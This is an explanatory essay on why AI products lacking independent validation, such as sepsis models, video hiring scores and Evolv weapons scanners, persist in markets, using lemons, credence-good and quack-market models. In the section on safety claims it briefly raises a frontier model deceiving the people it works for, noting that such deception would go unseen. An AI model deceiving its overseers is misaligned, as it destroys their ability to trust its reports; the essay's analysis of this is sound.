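# Why scientifically weak AI products survive in the market, and what that implies for AI safety claims

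## What is a scientifically weak AI product, and why would a market be expected to remove it?

A scientifically weak AI product is one that a company sells for a purpose that no sound, independent evidence shows it serves. Hospitals, schools, police forces and employers have all bought such products, including software meant to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and software that scores job applicants from a short video. Some buyers went ahead despite evidence against the product. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that New York's transit authority, the MTA, continued with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said "They just don't work" about the AI-based detectors that schools use to catch cheating, in a talk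 that Murray reports in *How to spot real value in AI*.

According to elementary economics, a firm selling a useless product should lose its customers to a firm selling a useful one, especially when most of those customers are large organisations with lawyers and purchasing departments. This often fails to happen, and the reasons now matter for AI safety too. The companies that build the most capable models tell their customers that the models are safe, and a customer may be no better able to check that claim than a hospital was to check its sepsis software.

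### Four grades of weakness

An AI product is scientifically weak if the evidence for it lacks independent validation, meaning a test on data like the buyer's own, done by people the seller neither employs nor pays. A weak product may still work well, but the buyer has no good way to tell. Four situations fit this definition.

In the plainest case, nobody has tested the product. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments relaxed rules on data sharing so that more people could build AI tools against the disease. Critics raised privacy and security concerns, but Raji and colleagues report that for some time nobody established whether the tools were useful. Researchers later found them unfit for clinical work.

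In other cases, only the seller has tested the product. In 2018, Microsoft announced, based on its own study, that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers then repeated the comparison with whole documents and expert human translators, and found that the software did not match the humans.

Other products have failed an independent test. Hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, when outside researchers found that it was poorly calibrated for other hospital settings, meaning its risk estimates did not match how often patients there developed sepsis. The product in the MTA's pilot is another example, since it did badly in the buyer's own trial.

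The remaining case is a product that is sound for one use but sold for another. Amazon marketed its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police forces with the confidence threshold for a match set at 80% or 85%. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran it at the default setting, the software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%, but Raji and colleagues traced this advice to manuals that end users did not read. IBM sold Watson, which could do certain narrow tasks, to hospitals as a general solution to their problems. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its contract after spending $62 million.

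A product can move between these grades, as Microsoft's translator did once outsiders looked at it. None of the grades implies fraud, which depends on what the seller knew and said. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed that its software replaced accountants, but former employees said dozens of human accountants did most of the work. If they are right, the company's claim was false. The seller of an untested product, by contrast, may sincerely believe in it. American consumer law partly bypasses this distinction, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without showing intent to deceive.

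### Snake oil and the functionality assumption

Narayanan's interest in the subject began with a phone call in 2019. According to NDTV's *AI Snake Oil Exposing the Truth Behind Overhyped Claims*, an employee of a company that sold video-based hiring software told him that the company's tools did not work and probably never could. The employee called them snake oil, after the quack remedies of the nineteenth century, and the phrase later became the title of *AI Snake Oil* (2025), which Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton.

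Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that AI snake oil is AI that "doesn't work as advertised and probably can't work as advertised." In an earlier Semafor interview, *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, he limited the term to AI that does not work at all, and said most of it is predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen or what people will do. The earlier definition is stricter, since a tool can fall short of its advertising and still do something. Snake oil is a narrower idea than scientific weakness, because calling a product snake oil asserts that it fails, while a product is weak if nobody has shown that it succeeds. Narayanan does not apply the term to AI in general, and in the MIT talk he called generative AI, which produces text, images and code, useful to "basically every knowledge worker."

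Raji and her co-authors came at the matter from the side of policy. Their complaint was that critics of AI, as much as its promoters, took for granted that the systems worked. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, checked that the tool selected protected groups at no less than 80% of the usual rate, and seldom asked whether its scores predicted anything about job performance. The authors called this the functionality assumption. Against it they set a taxonomy of failures in four families:

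- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face;
- engineering failures, such as bad training data;
- failures after deployment, when conditions change or users do something unforeseen;
- failures of communication, where the seller overstates what the product does.

They built the taxonomy from 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, in a database of incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. The cases are good evidence that AI products fail in many ways but poor evidence of how often they fail, because products that work without incident don't enter the database. Their method therefore doesn't support their remark that the market is "saturated" with dysfunctional products. They also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", a 2022 judgement that has dated badly, but their case against the functionality assumption doesn't depend on it. The *International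 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced the taxonomy for general-purpose models, with the added difficulty that representative tests of such models are hard to design, so it is hard to say firmly whether they work.

### Why a market might be expected to cope

The expectation that bad products disappear rests on what economists call market selection, the idea that competition removes firms that serve buyers badly. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the argument its evolutionary form. Firms survive if they make profits and vanish if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations along only one of them. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might take them for shrewd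 planners. Friedman (1953) used the same reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns. A business whose habits happen to suit the market gains the resources to grow, while others tend to lose resources and last only as long as money comes in from outside.

Both economists were writing about which firms survive, not whether their products work. Their argument applies to products only if we also assume that what buyers pay depends on how well the product performs. For that to be true, failures have to become visible, and buyers have to blame the product for them while another supplier is still available.

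Buyers cannot always tell whether a product works. After reports of cheating in English tests for foreign students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for candidates who had someone else take the exam for them. According to Raji and colleagues, ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and began cancelling visas anyway. In the dispute that followed, experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. A customer who cannot tell a 1% error rate from a 30% one gives the seller no commercial reason to aim for the lower rate.

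The market selects products by their sales, so when the premise fails, selection continues but no longer favors products that work. Suppose two vendors each sell a diagnostic tool to 100 hospitals at $10,000 a year, and one of them spends $300,000 a year on independent validation. If hospitals renew both contracts at the same rate, the vendor that tests nothing is $300,000 a year better off, and by Friedman's reasoning it is the one that expands. Validation pays only if it brings in extra customers or lets the vendor that validates charge each hospital at least $3,000 more, and hospitals will pay that only if they can see what they are getting for it.

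Alchian, more careful than some who have borrowed from him, noted that the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf," so in a field where no product works, some seller will still come first. He also did not treat long survival as proof of merit, and he illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, by luck alone. Similarly, a vendor's twenty years in business are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar vendors started out. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) adds that in some models, where prices shift as some firms grow and others shrink, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

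Defenders of markets sensibly reply that a seller who hopes for repeat business has reason to protect its reputation by behaving well, even when a single customer could not detect bad behavior. But some proponents concede that this incentive has limits. According to an article at Econlib, an online library of economics, there is little basis for repeat dealing where people buy rarely, as with medical therapies or divorces, but middlemen can vouch for the seller instead.

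### What the buyer can see

How much feedback a market gets depends a good deal on what it sells. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, because a motorist whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part.

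AI products fall into all three classes. Transcription software is close to a search good, since a clinic can run its own recordings through a trial version and read the results. A program that forecasts demand for a supermarket is an experience good, since the manager can compare its forecasts with actual sales after a few weeks. The video-interview score is a credence good, because an employer sees how the people it hired turn out but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. In the MIT talk, Narayanan called such software "an elaborate random-number generator" and cited experiments in which adding a bookshelf to the background, or removing a pair of glasses, radically changed a candidate's score. Employers might never have discovered this through years of ordinary use.

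Whether a product belongs to this class depends on the buyer as well as the product. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. Presumably the doctors knew when to decline. The paper also shows that a market can keep expert sellers honest without outside help if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, it must be wasteful to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another, and either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert supplied or the law must make the expert liable for an inadequate one. The last condition is hard to meet for products like video-scoring software. Verifying that the software arrived doesn't tell the employer whether its scores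 mean anything, and liability is little help to a customer who cannot show that the product failed.

### When good sellers leave

When buyers can't see differences in quality, bad products can enter a market and also push good ones out. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this happens with used cars. Sellers know whether their car is sound or a "lemon" but buyers don't, so all cars sell for the same price. That price reflects average quality, so it is too low for owners of sound cars, who keep them. This reduces the average quality of the cars on sale, which lowers the price.

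Suppose equal numbers of vendors sell three grades of an AI tool. A sound tool is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs $80,000 to supply, because the vendor has paid for careful development and testing. A middling tool is worth $60,000 and costs $45,000. A poor one is worth $10,000 and costs $5,000. Hospitals know this mix but cannot tell the tools apart, so they will pay at most the average worth of the tools on offer.

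| Tools on offer | Most a hospital will pay | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, middling, poor | about $57,000 | Sound vendors, whose costs are $80,000 |
| Middling, poor | $35,000 | Middling vendors, whose costs are $45,000 |
| Poor only | $10,000 | Nobody |

Every hospital would have paid a sound vendor's costs if it could have recognised one. In Akerlof's version, even the worst goods go unsold. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less. The average quality of these cars is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. No cars are sold, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counted this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose. *When Life Gives You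 AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the model as an experiment with AI systems in place of cars.

Akerlof's model fits weak AI products only in part. His buyers can't judge a particular car but have a realistic idea of average quality, so they protect themselves by paying little. A hospital that spends $62 million is not protecting itself this way. Akerlof's sellers also know the quality of what they sell, whereas the vendor of an untested product may know as little about it as the customer does. The model explains well why a careful vendor struggles to earn back the cost of being careful, but it does not explain why buyers pay high prices for products that do not work.

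### Agents, certificates and claims about safety

Part of that explanation may lie in who does the buying. The buyer has been a single party in all the examples so far, but this is seldom true in an institution. A principal-agent gap is the difference between what the person who chooses a product gains and what the people it is bought for need. The head of a school district may gain by being seen to act on cheating, while pupils need to avoid being falsely accused. Economists apply the same framework to sellers and buyers. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics treats fraud as a special case of the agency relationship, in which a better-informed agent steers the principal's decisions for the agent's own benefit.

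Akerlof thought hidden quality could be counteracted by institutions such as guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and other professionals. Another such institution is the certificate, a third party's statement that a product or company meets a stated standard. A certificate can rescue a lemons market if buyers have reason to believe it. It is less certain that they do under seller-pays certification, where the seller chooses and pays the certifier.

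A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety claim is its developer's statement that the model will not cause a named kind of harm, or that its safeguards work, for example that a filter stops requests for help in making a biological weapon. An alignment claim is a safety claim about the model's own aims and conduct rather than the safeguards around it, for example that the model does not deceive the people it works for. A company can learn a good deal about a model's coding skill by giving it code to write, but it learns much less about whether the model is deceptive from a month without visible deception, because successful deception would look the same.

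## Why does competition not always drive out products that do nothing?

Akerlof's buyers have a realistic idea of average quality, so they would pay nothing in a market where every product was worthless. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models several quacks competing on price for patients who are equally likely to recover whether or not they buy a treatment. Rational patients would buy nothing, but the patients in this model judge from anecdotes, so the quacks stay in business.

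### One anecdote per seller

*Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth* (Szech, 2011) describes how these patients choose a seller. Each patient hears from one former client of each seller. If the client recovered, the patient concludes that the seller always succeeds; if not, that the seller never does. The patient then goes to the cheapest seller with a good report.

School districts buying software could behave similarly. Suppose that truancy falls in half of all districts in any given year, whatever they do, and that several vendors sell anti-truancy software that has no effect. Each district phones one existing customer of each vendor before choosing. With one vendor, half the districts hear a success story. With *k* vendors, the chance of hearing at least one is 1 − 0.5^*k*, which is 75% for two vendors and about 97% for five. Each new vendor brings more buyers into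 the market without making any product better.

Suppose a district would pay up to $100,000 for software it believed in, an extra copy costs the vendor nothing, and half the districts have heard good things about any given vendor. A lone vendor charges that half $100,000 each, collecting an average of $50,000 across all districts. With two vendors, a quarter of the districts have heard good things about vendor A and bad things about vendor B. Vendor A could charge those districts $100,000 each, an average of $25,000 across all districts. It therefore has no reason to charge less than $50,000, because it would then average less than $25,000 even if it won every district that had heard good things about it. Each vendor has to vary its price unpredictably between $50,000 and $100,000, since the other would undercut any fixed price by a dollar. Together the two vendors collect an average of $50,000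 per district, the same as the lone vendor.

Szech's general solution covers this case. If a share α of the anecdotes is good and there are *n* sellers, prices range from (1 − α)^(*n*−1) of the most a buyer will pay up to that full amount, and each seller earns α(1 − α)^(*n*−1) of that amount per potential buyer. Because the product adds nothing, buyers lose, in total, what the sellers collect.

| Vendors | Districts hearing a success story (half improve anyway) | Average spending per district | Districts hearing a success story (a fifth improve anyway) | Average spending per district |
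|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| 2 | 75% | $50,000 | 36% | $32,000 |
| 3 | 88% | $37,500 | 49% | $38,400 |
| 5 | 97% | $15,600 | 67% | $41,000 |
| 10 | 99.9% | $1,000 | 89% | $26,800 |

When improvement is common, competition soon makes the useless product cheap. When only a fifth of districts improve, average spending per district doubles as the number of vendors rises from one to five, and only then starts to fall. Real markets may never reach the lowest spending in the table, because vendors have fixed costs. If a fifth of districts improve and each vendor must recover $5,000 per district, only seven vendors can survive, and districts keep spending about $36,700 each.

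A wary district might also phone a district that did not buy the product. If half of all districts improve anyway, half of the callers would hear of a district that improved without the product, and they would not buy it. The rest would carry on as before, so the calls would save half the money.

Spiegler also let the quacks choose which treatments to offer. They chose treatments as different from each other's as possible, which weakened price competition. Patients still lost out under measures that would push low-quality firms out of a standard market, and Spiegler concluded that ordinary competition policy may be ineffective as long as patients reason from anecdotes.

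There is some evidence that people follow this rule, though it is crude for a hospital with a purchasing department. Szech asked 93 people, mostly students in Bonn, to choose a dentist for a tooth cleaning, given each dentist's price and one online rating. 74% picked the cheapest dentist with a good rating, even though many participants remarked that a single rating carried little information. The choice was hypothetical, and a large buyer can collect more evidence than one rating. A district that compared fifty users of the software with fifty non-users would probably see no difference and decide not to buy it. The model also fits badly where the buyer can see what the product contributed. A firm trying out translation software can read the translation, and would reject nonsense even if another customer was happy with the product.

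Spiegler assumes that buyers hear a fair sample of anecdotes, but reviews can overrepresent successes. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with the results of a clinical trial. About six months into the diet, 93% of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing 10 kg or more, compared with 27% of the trial's participants. The gap was similar in every period from 1996 to 2012, so a burst of fake reviews is an unlikely cause. The researchers think people who do well are keener to write about it. A vendor's list of reference customers is probably even more skewed, since the vendor chooses who is on it.

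Timing can mislead buyers too. *Diseases that resolve spontaneously can increase the belief that ineffective treatments work* (Blanco and Matute) is about illnesses that clear up by themselves, where patients may credit a treatment with an improvement that follows it. A district that buys software after an unusually bad year may make the same mistake, because the next year will often be better anyway.

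### When some of the products work

A product that works may not drive the others out of the market. Szech modeled a market in which sellers' cure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each seller knows its own cure rate, and better sellers charge more. Patients still choose the cheapest seller with a good report, who is now also the worst of those with a good report. The share of patients who recover rises from a third with one seller to about 51% with three, then falls toward zero as the number of sellers grows. Taking payments into account, patients do best with eight sellers, because prices fall faster than quality up to that point. In *Becoming a bad doctor* (2011), Szech let the sellers know each other's abilities as well, and found that every doctor, "no matter how bad," earns a profit.

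The damage here comes from patients shopping on price. If a regulator fixed the price, patients would have no reason to prefer the weakest recommended seller, and the share cured would rise towards two thirds as sellers entered. Szech also acknowledges that patients who gave an anecdote its proper weight would avoid the collapse. For AI products, the collapse also looks unlikely because the better product does not necessarily cost more. But a vendor whose product works would still have to compete on price with every useless product that has a satisfied customer.

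These patients buy only once, whereas a hospital renews its contracts and might learn from experience. *Experts and quacks* (Sandford, 2010) models customers who learn through repeated dealings, and some quacks still survive. The experts need the quacks, presumably because if every firm were known to be expert, customers would put any bad outcome down to bad luck, and no firm would have a reason to pay for expertise. The share of experts also falls as switching becomes more costly for customers, and switching is expensive once a hospital has built a program into its records system.

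### Treatments that spread because they fail

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) explains the success of useless remedies with a model that has no prices or sellers. Sick people in the model copy treatments they see others using. They do not favor the better ones, because it is hard to tell whether someone else's remedy worked. They do judge their own results, and the worse a treatment works, the sooner they give it up.

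This last assumption should favor good treatments, but a good treatment also cures people, and in the simplest version of the model, others no longer see them using it once they are cured. The number of people each user converts is the rate at which they convert others multiplied by the time they spend both ill and still using the treatment.

Suppose each user of a remedy wins one convert a month, ignoring deaths. With a useless remedy, users recover at a rate of 0.5 a month and give up at a rate of 0.25, so the average user stays visible for 1/0.75 months and wins about 1.3 converts, which is enough for the remedy to spread. An effective remedy raises the recovery rate to 1.5 and cuts the rate of giving up to 0.05, so its average user is visible for 1/1.55 months and wins about 0.65 converts, and the remedy dies out.

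Tanaka and colleagues found that even harmful remedies could win in this way when people usually recover unaided and rarely abandon a treatment. Effective treatments gain the advantage if the illness keeps coming back, if people go on using the treatment after they recover, or if they quickly drop treatments that fail. They also gain it if onlookers can see the results for themselves, which the researchers suggest is why useless farming or hunting techniques are rarer than useless medicines.

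For most AI products, conditions favor the good ones. A hospital with a useful sepsis tool keeps using it on new patients, so the useful tool is on display for longest. An ineffective product can be on display for longer when an institution buys software to solve a single problem, such as clearing a backlog of benefit claims. The project closes if the program works but may run for years if it doesn't, and staff will keep describing it to colleagues from other agencies. Training can discourage institutions from abandoning a wider range of products. Tanaka and colleagues expect people to persist with treatments that are hard to learn, and an institution that has retrained hundreds of employees on a new system has a similar reason to persist.

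### What people did when some AI systems were bad

These models all assume how people choose, whereas Erlei and colleagues observed 330 people choosing in their version of Akerlof's market. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

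The experiment had seven conditions. Bad systems made up 30%, 60% or 90% of the pool. For each share, one group of 50 people saw no information about the systems and another group of 50 saw an accuracy label. All the good systems had high accuracy scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented products that test well and then fail on new data. The seventh group, of 30 people, had full information about the systems in the 90% pool.

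The 60% pool shows how much an imperfect label can be worth. A correct answer earned 30 coins, so a good system brought in 27 on average and a bad one 4.5. The researchers assumed that people answering for themselves would be right 55% of the time, which is worth 16.5 coins. Choosing a system blindly yields 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, which is 3 fewer. For someone who considers only systems with a high score, Bayes' rule gives the probability of getting a good one:

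0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

The expected return is then 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than answering alone. The label makes a losing market profitable, even though a third of the recommended systems are bad.

People without labels hardly improved their estimates of how many systems were bad, even though they found out after every decision whether it had been right. They guessed too high when 30% of the systems were bad and too low when 60% or 90% were. Participants overall, with or without labels, handed over about 60% of decisions when 30% of the systems were bad, 48% when 60% were, and still 33% when 90% were.

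The labels did not clearly change how often people delegated, but people used them to pick better systems. Over ten decisions, labels added about 36 coins in the 30% pool and 24 in the 60% pool, or roughly one more correct answer in each case. In the 90% pool, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants with full information could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had always delegated, a loss of nearly a fifth. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a liking for control or lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but they did not test these explanations. A careful vendor could therefore prove its product's quality completely and still find that people make about four in ten decisions without it, and do worse as a result.

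The experiment had no real sellers or changing prices, so it cannot show whether bad products drive out good ones. Its bad systems were also unlike most weak products. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does worse than chance, and anyone who reversed its answers would be right 85% of the time. A product that does nothing would be right about half the time on these tasks, close to what people were expected to manage alone, and would be much harder to notice. Real buyers also seldom find out after every decision whether it was right. However, an institution can keep records over several years, and its choice of vendors does not change from one decision to the next.

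### Certificates that few buyers can read

Everyone in that experiment could read the labels, but *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which many users cannot. Two firms each choose between a quick, cheap AI model and a more reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. A firm with the reliable model can buy a certificate, which is always truthful. Users who understand the certificate value the extra reliability. The rest notice only that the product is slower and judge it on speed and price. If the extra reliability is worth *v* to a user, slowness lowers the product's value by ℓ and a share λ of users understands the certificate, then the average advantage that users perceive is λ*v* − ℓ.

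Suppose reliability is worth $20 to each user, slowness reduces the reliable model's value to them by $4, and the model costs the firm $6 more per user. The reliable model then creates $10 more value per user. But if only a fifth of users can read the certificate, the average advantage users perceive is 0.2 × $20 − $4, which is zero.

Suppose also that habits and preferences tie users loosely to one firm or the other, so that when both sell the quick model, each charges $10 and serves half the market. Each then earns an average of $5 per user across the whole market. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, leaving out the price of the certificate, a firm that switches to the reliable model keeps 40% of the market and earns $3.20 before development costs, so it will not switch. If every user could read the certificate, the same firm would win two thirds of the market and earn $8.89.

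Zhang and colleagues describe a quality trap, in which both firms sell the weaker model although users and firms together would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one. Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's market, who already have good or bad cars, these firms choose what to build, and neither builds the better model because too few customers would reward it. Making certificates easier to read increases that reward. Legal liability for errors makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell, whether or not customers read the certificates. A minimum standard removes the unreliable model from the market, even for people who only want help with a casual draft and can check it themselves.

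The result depends on users ignoring a certificate they do not understand. In practice, they might trust a product because it has one, or grow suspicious of a product that has none. According to an older argument in economics, such suspicion pushes good sellers to disclose their quality. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave this effect out. Including it would make the trap less likely, but buyers who trust certificates they cannot understand would reward an empty certificate as readily as a sound one. The model also uses the share of users who understand the certificate, while many AI products go to institutions that buy for thousands of people at once. A hospital group with one competent evaluator can act on a certificate for all its hospitals, so the share of purchases made by someone who understands it could be far higher than the share of users who do.

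## Who chooses the product, and what are they rewarded for?

A hospital group or school district can afford an evaluator who understands the evidence, but that helps only if the buyers want to know what the evaluator finds. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that it says use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took action against the company in 2024, said that schools made up half of its business and that more than 800 of them had its main product, Evolv Express.

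When a school district buys weapons scanners, an official signs the contract, guards run the machines, and taxpayers pay. Pupils walk through the scanners and are the ones hurt if a weapon gets through.

| Who | What they can learn about the scanner | What happens if they speak up |
|---|---|---|
| Official who signs | Whatever schools report back | Has to admit to a bad purchase |
| Guards and teachers | How often a laptop sets off the alarm | May be spared pointless searches, but risk a quarrel with their employer |
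| Pupils and parents | How often pupils are searched for nothing | May get a safer school, but have no say in the contract |
| Taxpayers | The price, if the contract is public | Save a few dollars each |
| Vendor | Its own test results and complaints from every customer | Loses sales |

The vendor knows the most about how well its product works and has the most to lose by disclosing it. Everyone else notices false alarms far more easily than missed weapons, which are usually discovered only when someone uses one. The FTC's complaint describes an October 2022 case in which a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

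### Buying after a crisis

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced in March 2024 that the city would test weapons scanners in the subway. Violent crime there is rare, but two shootings had recently made headlines. Adams said that "maintaining confidence in the system" was part of keeping New York safe (Fortune, 2024). Scanners can restore confidence within days, whether or not they would catch a gun.

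An official may also want protection from blame. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack at a school this year, and the official would suffer 100 units of blame if it happened without a scanner, but only 20 if there was one. Without a scanner, the expected blame is 1 unit. A scanner that never stops an attack reduces it to 0.2, and one that stops half of all attacks reduces it to 0.1. The useless scanner gives the official almost 90% as much protection from blame as the better one, though it doesn't protect the pupils at all. The official therefore has little reason to spend months finding out which scanner is better.

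This reasoning assumes that people will not ask afterwards whether the scanner worked. If the official would face the full 100 units for having bought a useless scanner, buying it would not protect the official.

Fear of blame can also stop a purchase. Tse and Karimov argue that the company gets most of the benefit when an AI product succeeds, while the person who vouched for it takes the blame when it fails. Members of a technical team may agree that a product is good, but none of them wants to be responsible for the decision to buy it. Tse and Karimov think this is one reason companies have been slow to adopt AI.

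But this caution depends on inaction being the safe choice, and after a shooting it no longer is. In Dorchester County, Maryland, school administrators were struggling with false alarms from their Evolv scanners. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes an email from that time: "Doing nothing was NOT an option." Once the contract is signed, the same fear that held up other purchases can discourage testing of this one, because whoever vouched for the product would have to answer for a bad result.

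### Purchases that escape review

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how their cities buy AI. In a full competition, the city publishes its requirements, a committee scores the proposals, and lawyers negotiate a contract. Cities acquire many AI tools without these steps. Employees can buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card, and in some cities they don't have to tell anyone. Cities can also bypass the process by using free tools, accepting donations, or copying another government's contract. Vendors sometimes add AI features to software that a city already uses.

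One procurement director explained that price thresholds are meant to direct scrutiny to the riskiest projects, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift." In one city in the study, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

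Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competitions. The interviews show how this happens but cannot establish how often, because the researchers found the seven cities through personal contacts and large cities were overrepresented.

Even when specialists review a product, they may have no power to stop the purchase. In one city with a compulsory AI review, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary," and the director refused to buy. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

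Vendors often cited intellectual property when declining to answer questions, including requests for separate accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Cities had to sign a contract before they could try a paywalled system. When vendors did supply figures, staff did not always know how to interpret them. A privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for a standard measure of statistical fit wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

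Buyers' secrecy makes it harder for cities to learn from one another. Many cities required employees to get permission before talking to the researchers, even anonymously. An employee who knows a product has failed may therefore be unable to warn colleagues in other cities, while the vendor can publicize its satisfied customers.

It is also unclear who should check a product once it is in use. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought the vendor should monitor or audit performance, although a vendor has little reason to report bad results. Four had evaluated products themselves, including one whose department used a gunshot detection system. Staff there had to invent their own measures because the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them.

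### What the scanners found

New York ran a trial before signing a contract. Police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal. If each knife set off one alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false. At the trial's rate of false alarms per scan, a million scans would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

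The scanners found no guns, which is harder to interpret. Sommerfeldt notes in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that riders could decline the scan and enter through another turnstile. Perhaps nobody was carrying a gun, or people with guns avoided the scanners, or the scanners missed the guns. The police could have tested the last explanation by sending officers through with concealed guns. Their four-sentence public statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many riders refused.

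A school district in Madera, California, did run a test of this kind. Its safety director told Cera and Koppelman that law enforcement officers had walked through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" and that the scanners worked, though some small knives could get through on the lighter settings. The test is better evidence than a month of ordinary use, but without counts of hits and misses, other districts cannot compare the scanner with a metal detector.

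In Dorchester County, the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, or one for every 272 alerts. If each alert took a minute to check, staff would have spent nearly 560 hours on them. The district might still think this worthwhile if the 123 weapons included several guns. The checks took up the time of people who had not chosen the product, including pupils who had to wait while someone checked their laptops.

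### Why most customers stayed

By the time the FTC acted, Evolv had sold many of its scanners on multi-year contracts. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners could detect all weapons, were more accurate than metal detectors and cut labor costs by 70%. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the complaint called the difference between "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction," since the scanners detect only metal objects. Evolv settled in November 2024 without paying a fine or admitting guilt.

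The settlement let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Cera and Koppelman report that it excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had ordered more after trying the first ones, or had run a pilot of at least 30 days. Evolv estimated that eligible customers accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue. Schools that had run pilots were presumably excluded because they had seen for themselves what they were buying. But in a month of use, they would have seen the false alarms and probably not the weapons the scanners missed.

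Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. It signed too late to qualify for cancellation. Money already spent should not affect the decision to keep a product, but payments still owed are a real reason to go on using it. An official who cancels also has to acknowledge a questionable purchase as a loss. NBC Chicago found that the school district in Rockford, Illinois, had spent over $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners had found five knives, at a cost of more than $500,000 per knife, not counting any weapons they deterred pupils from bringing.

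Many customers said they were happy with the product, so contracts alone do not explain why they stayed. Cera and Koppelman quote the operations director of a New Jersey theatre, who praised the scanner's speed and reliability, and the security director of the Niagara Falls school district, who liked that it showed where on the body a weapon was. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. The school officials Cera and Koppelman interviewed were responsible for security in their districts and would have found it awkward to call the scanners a mistake. Still, a scanner can be useful to a school even if it falls well short of its advertising.

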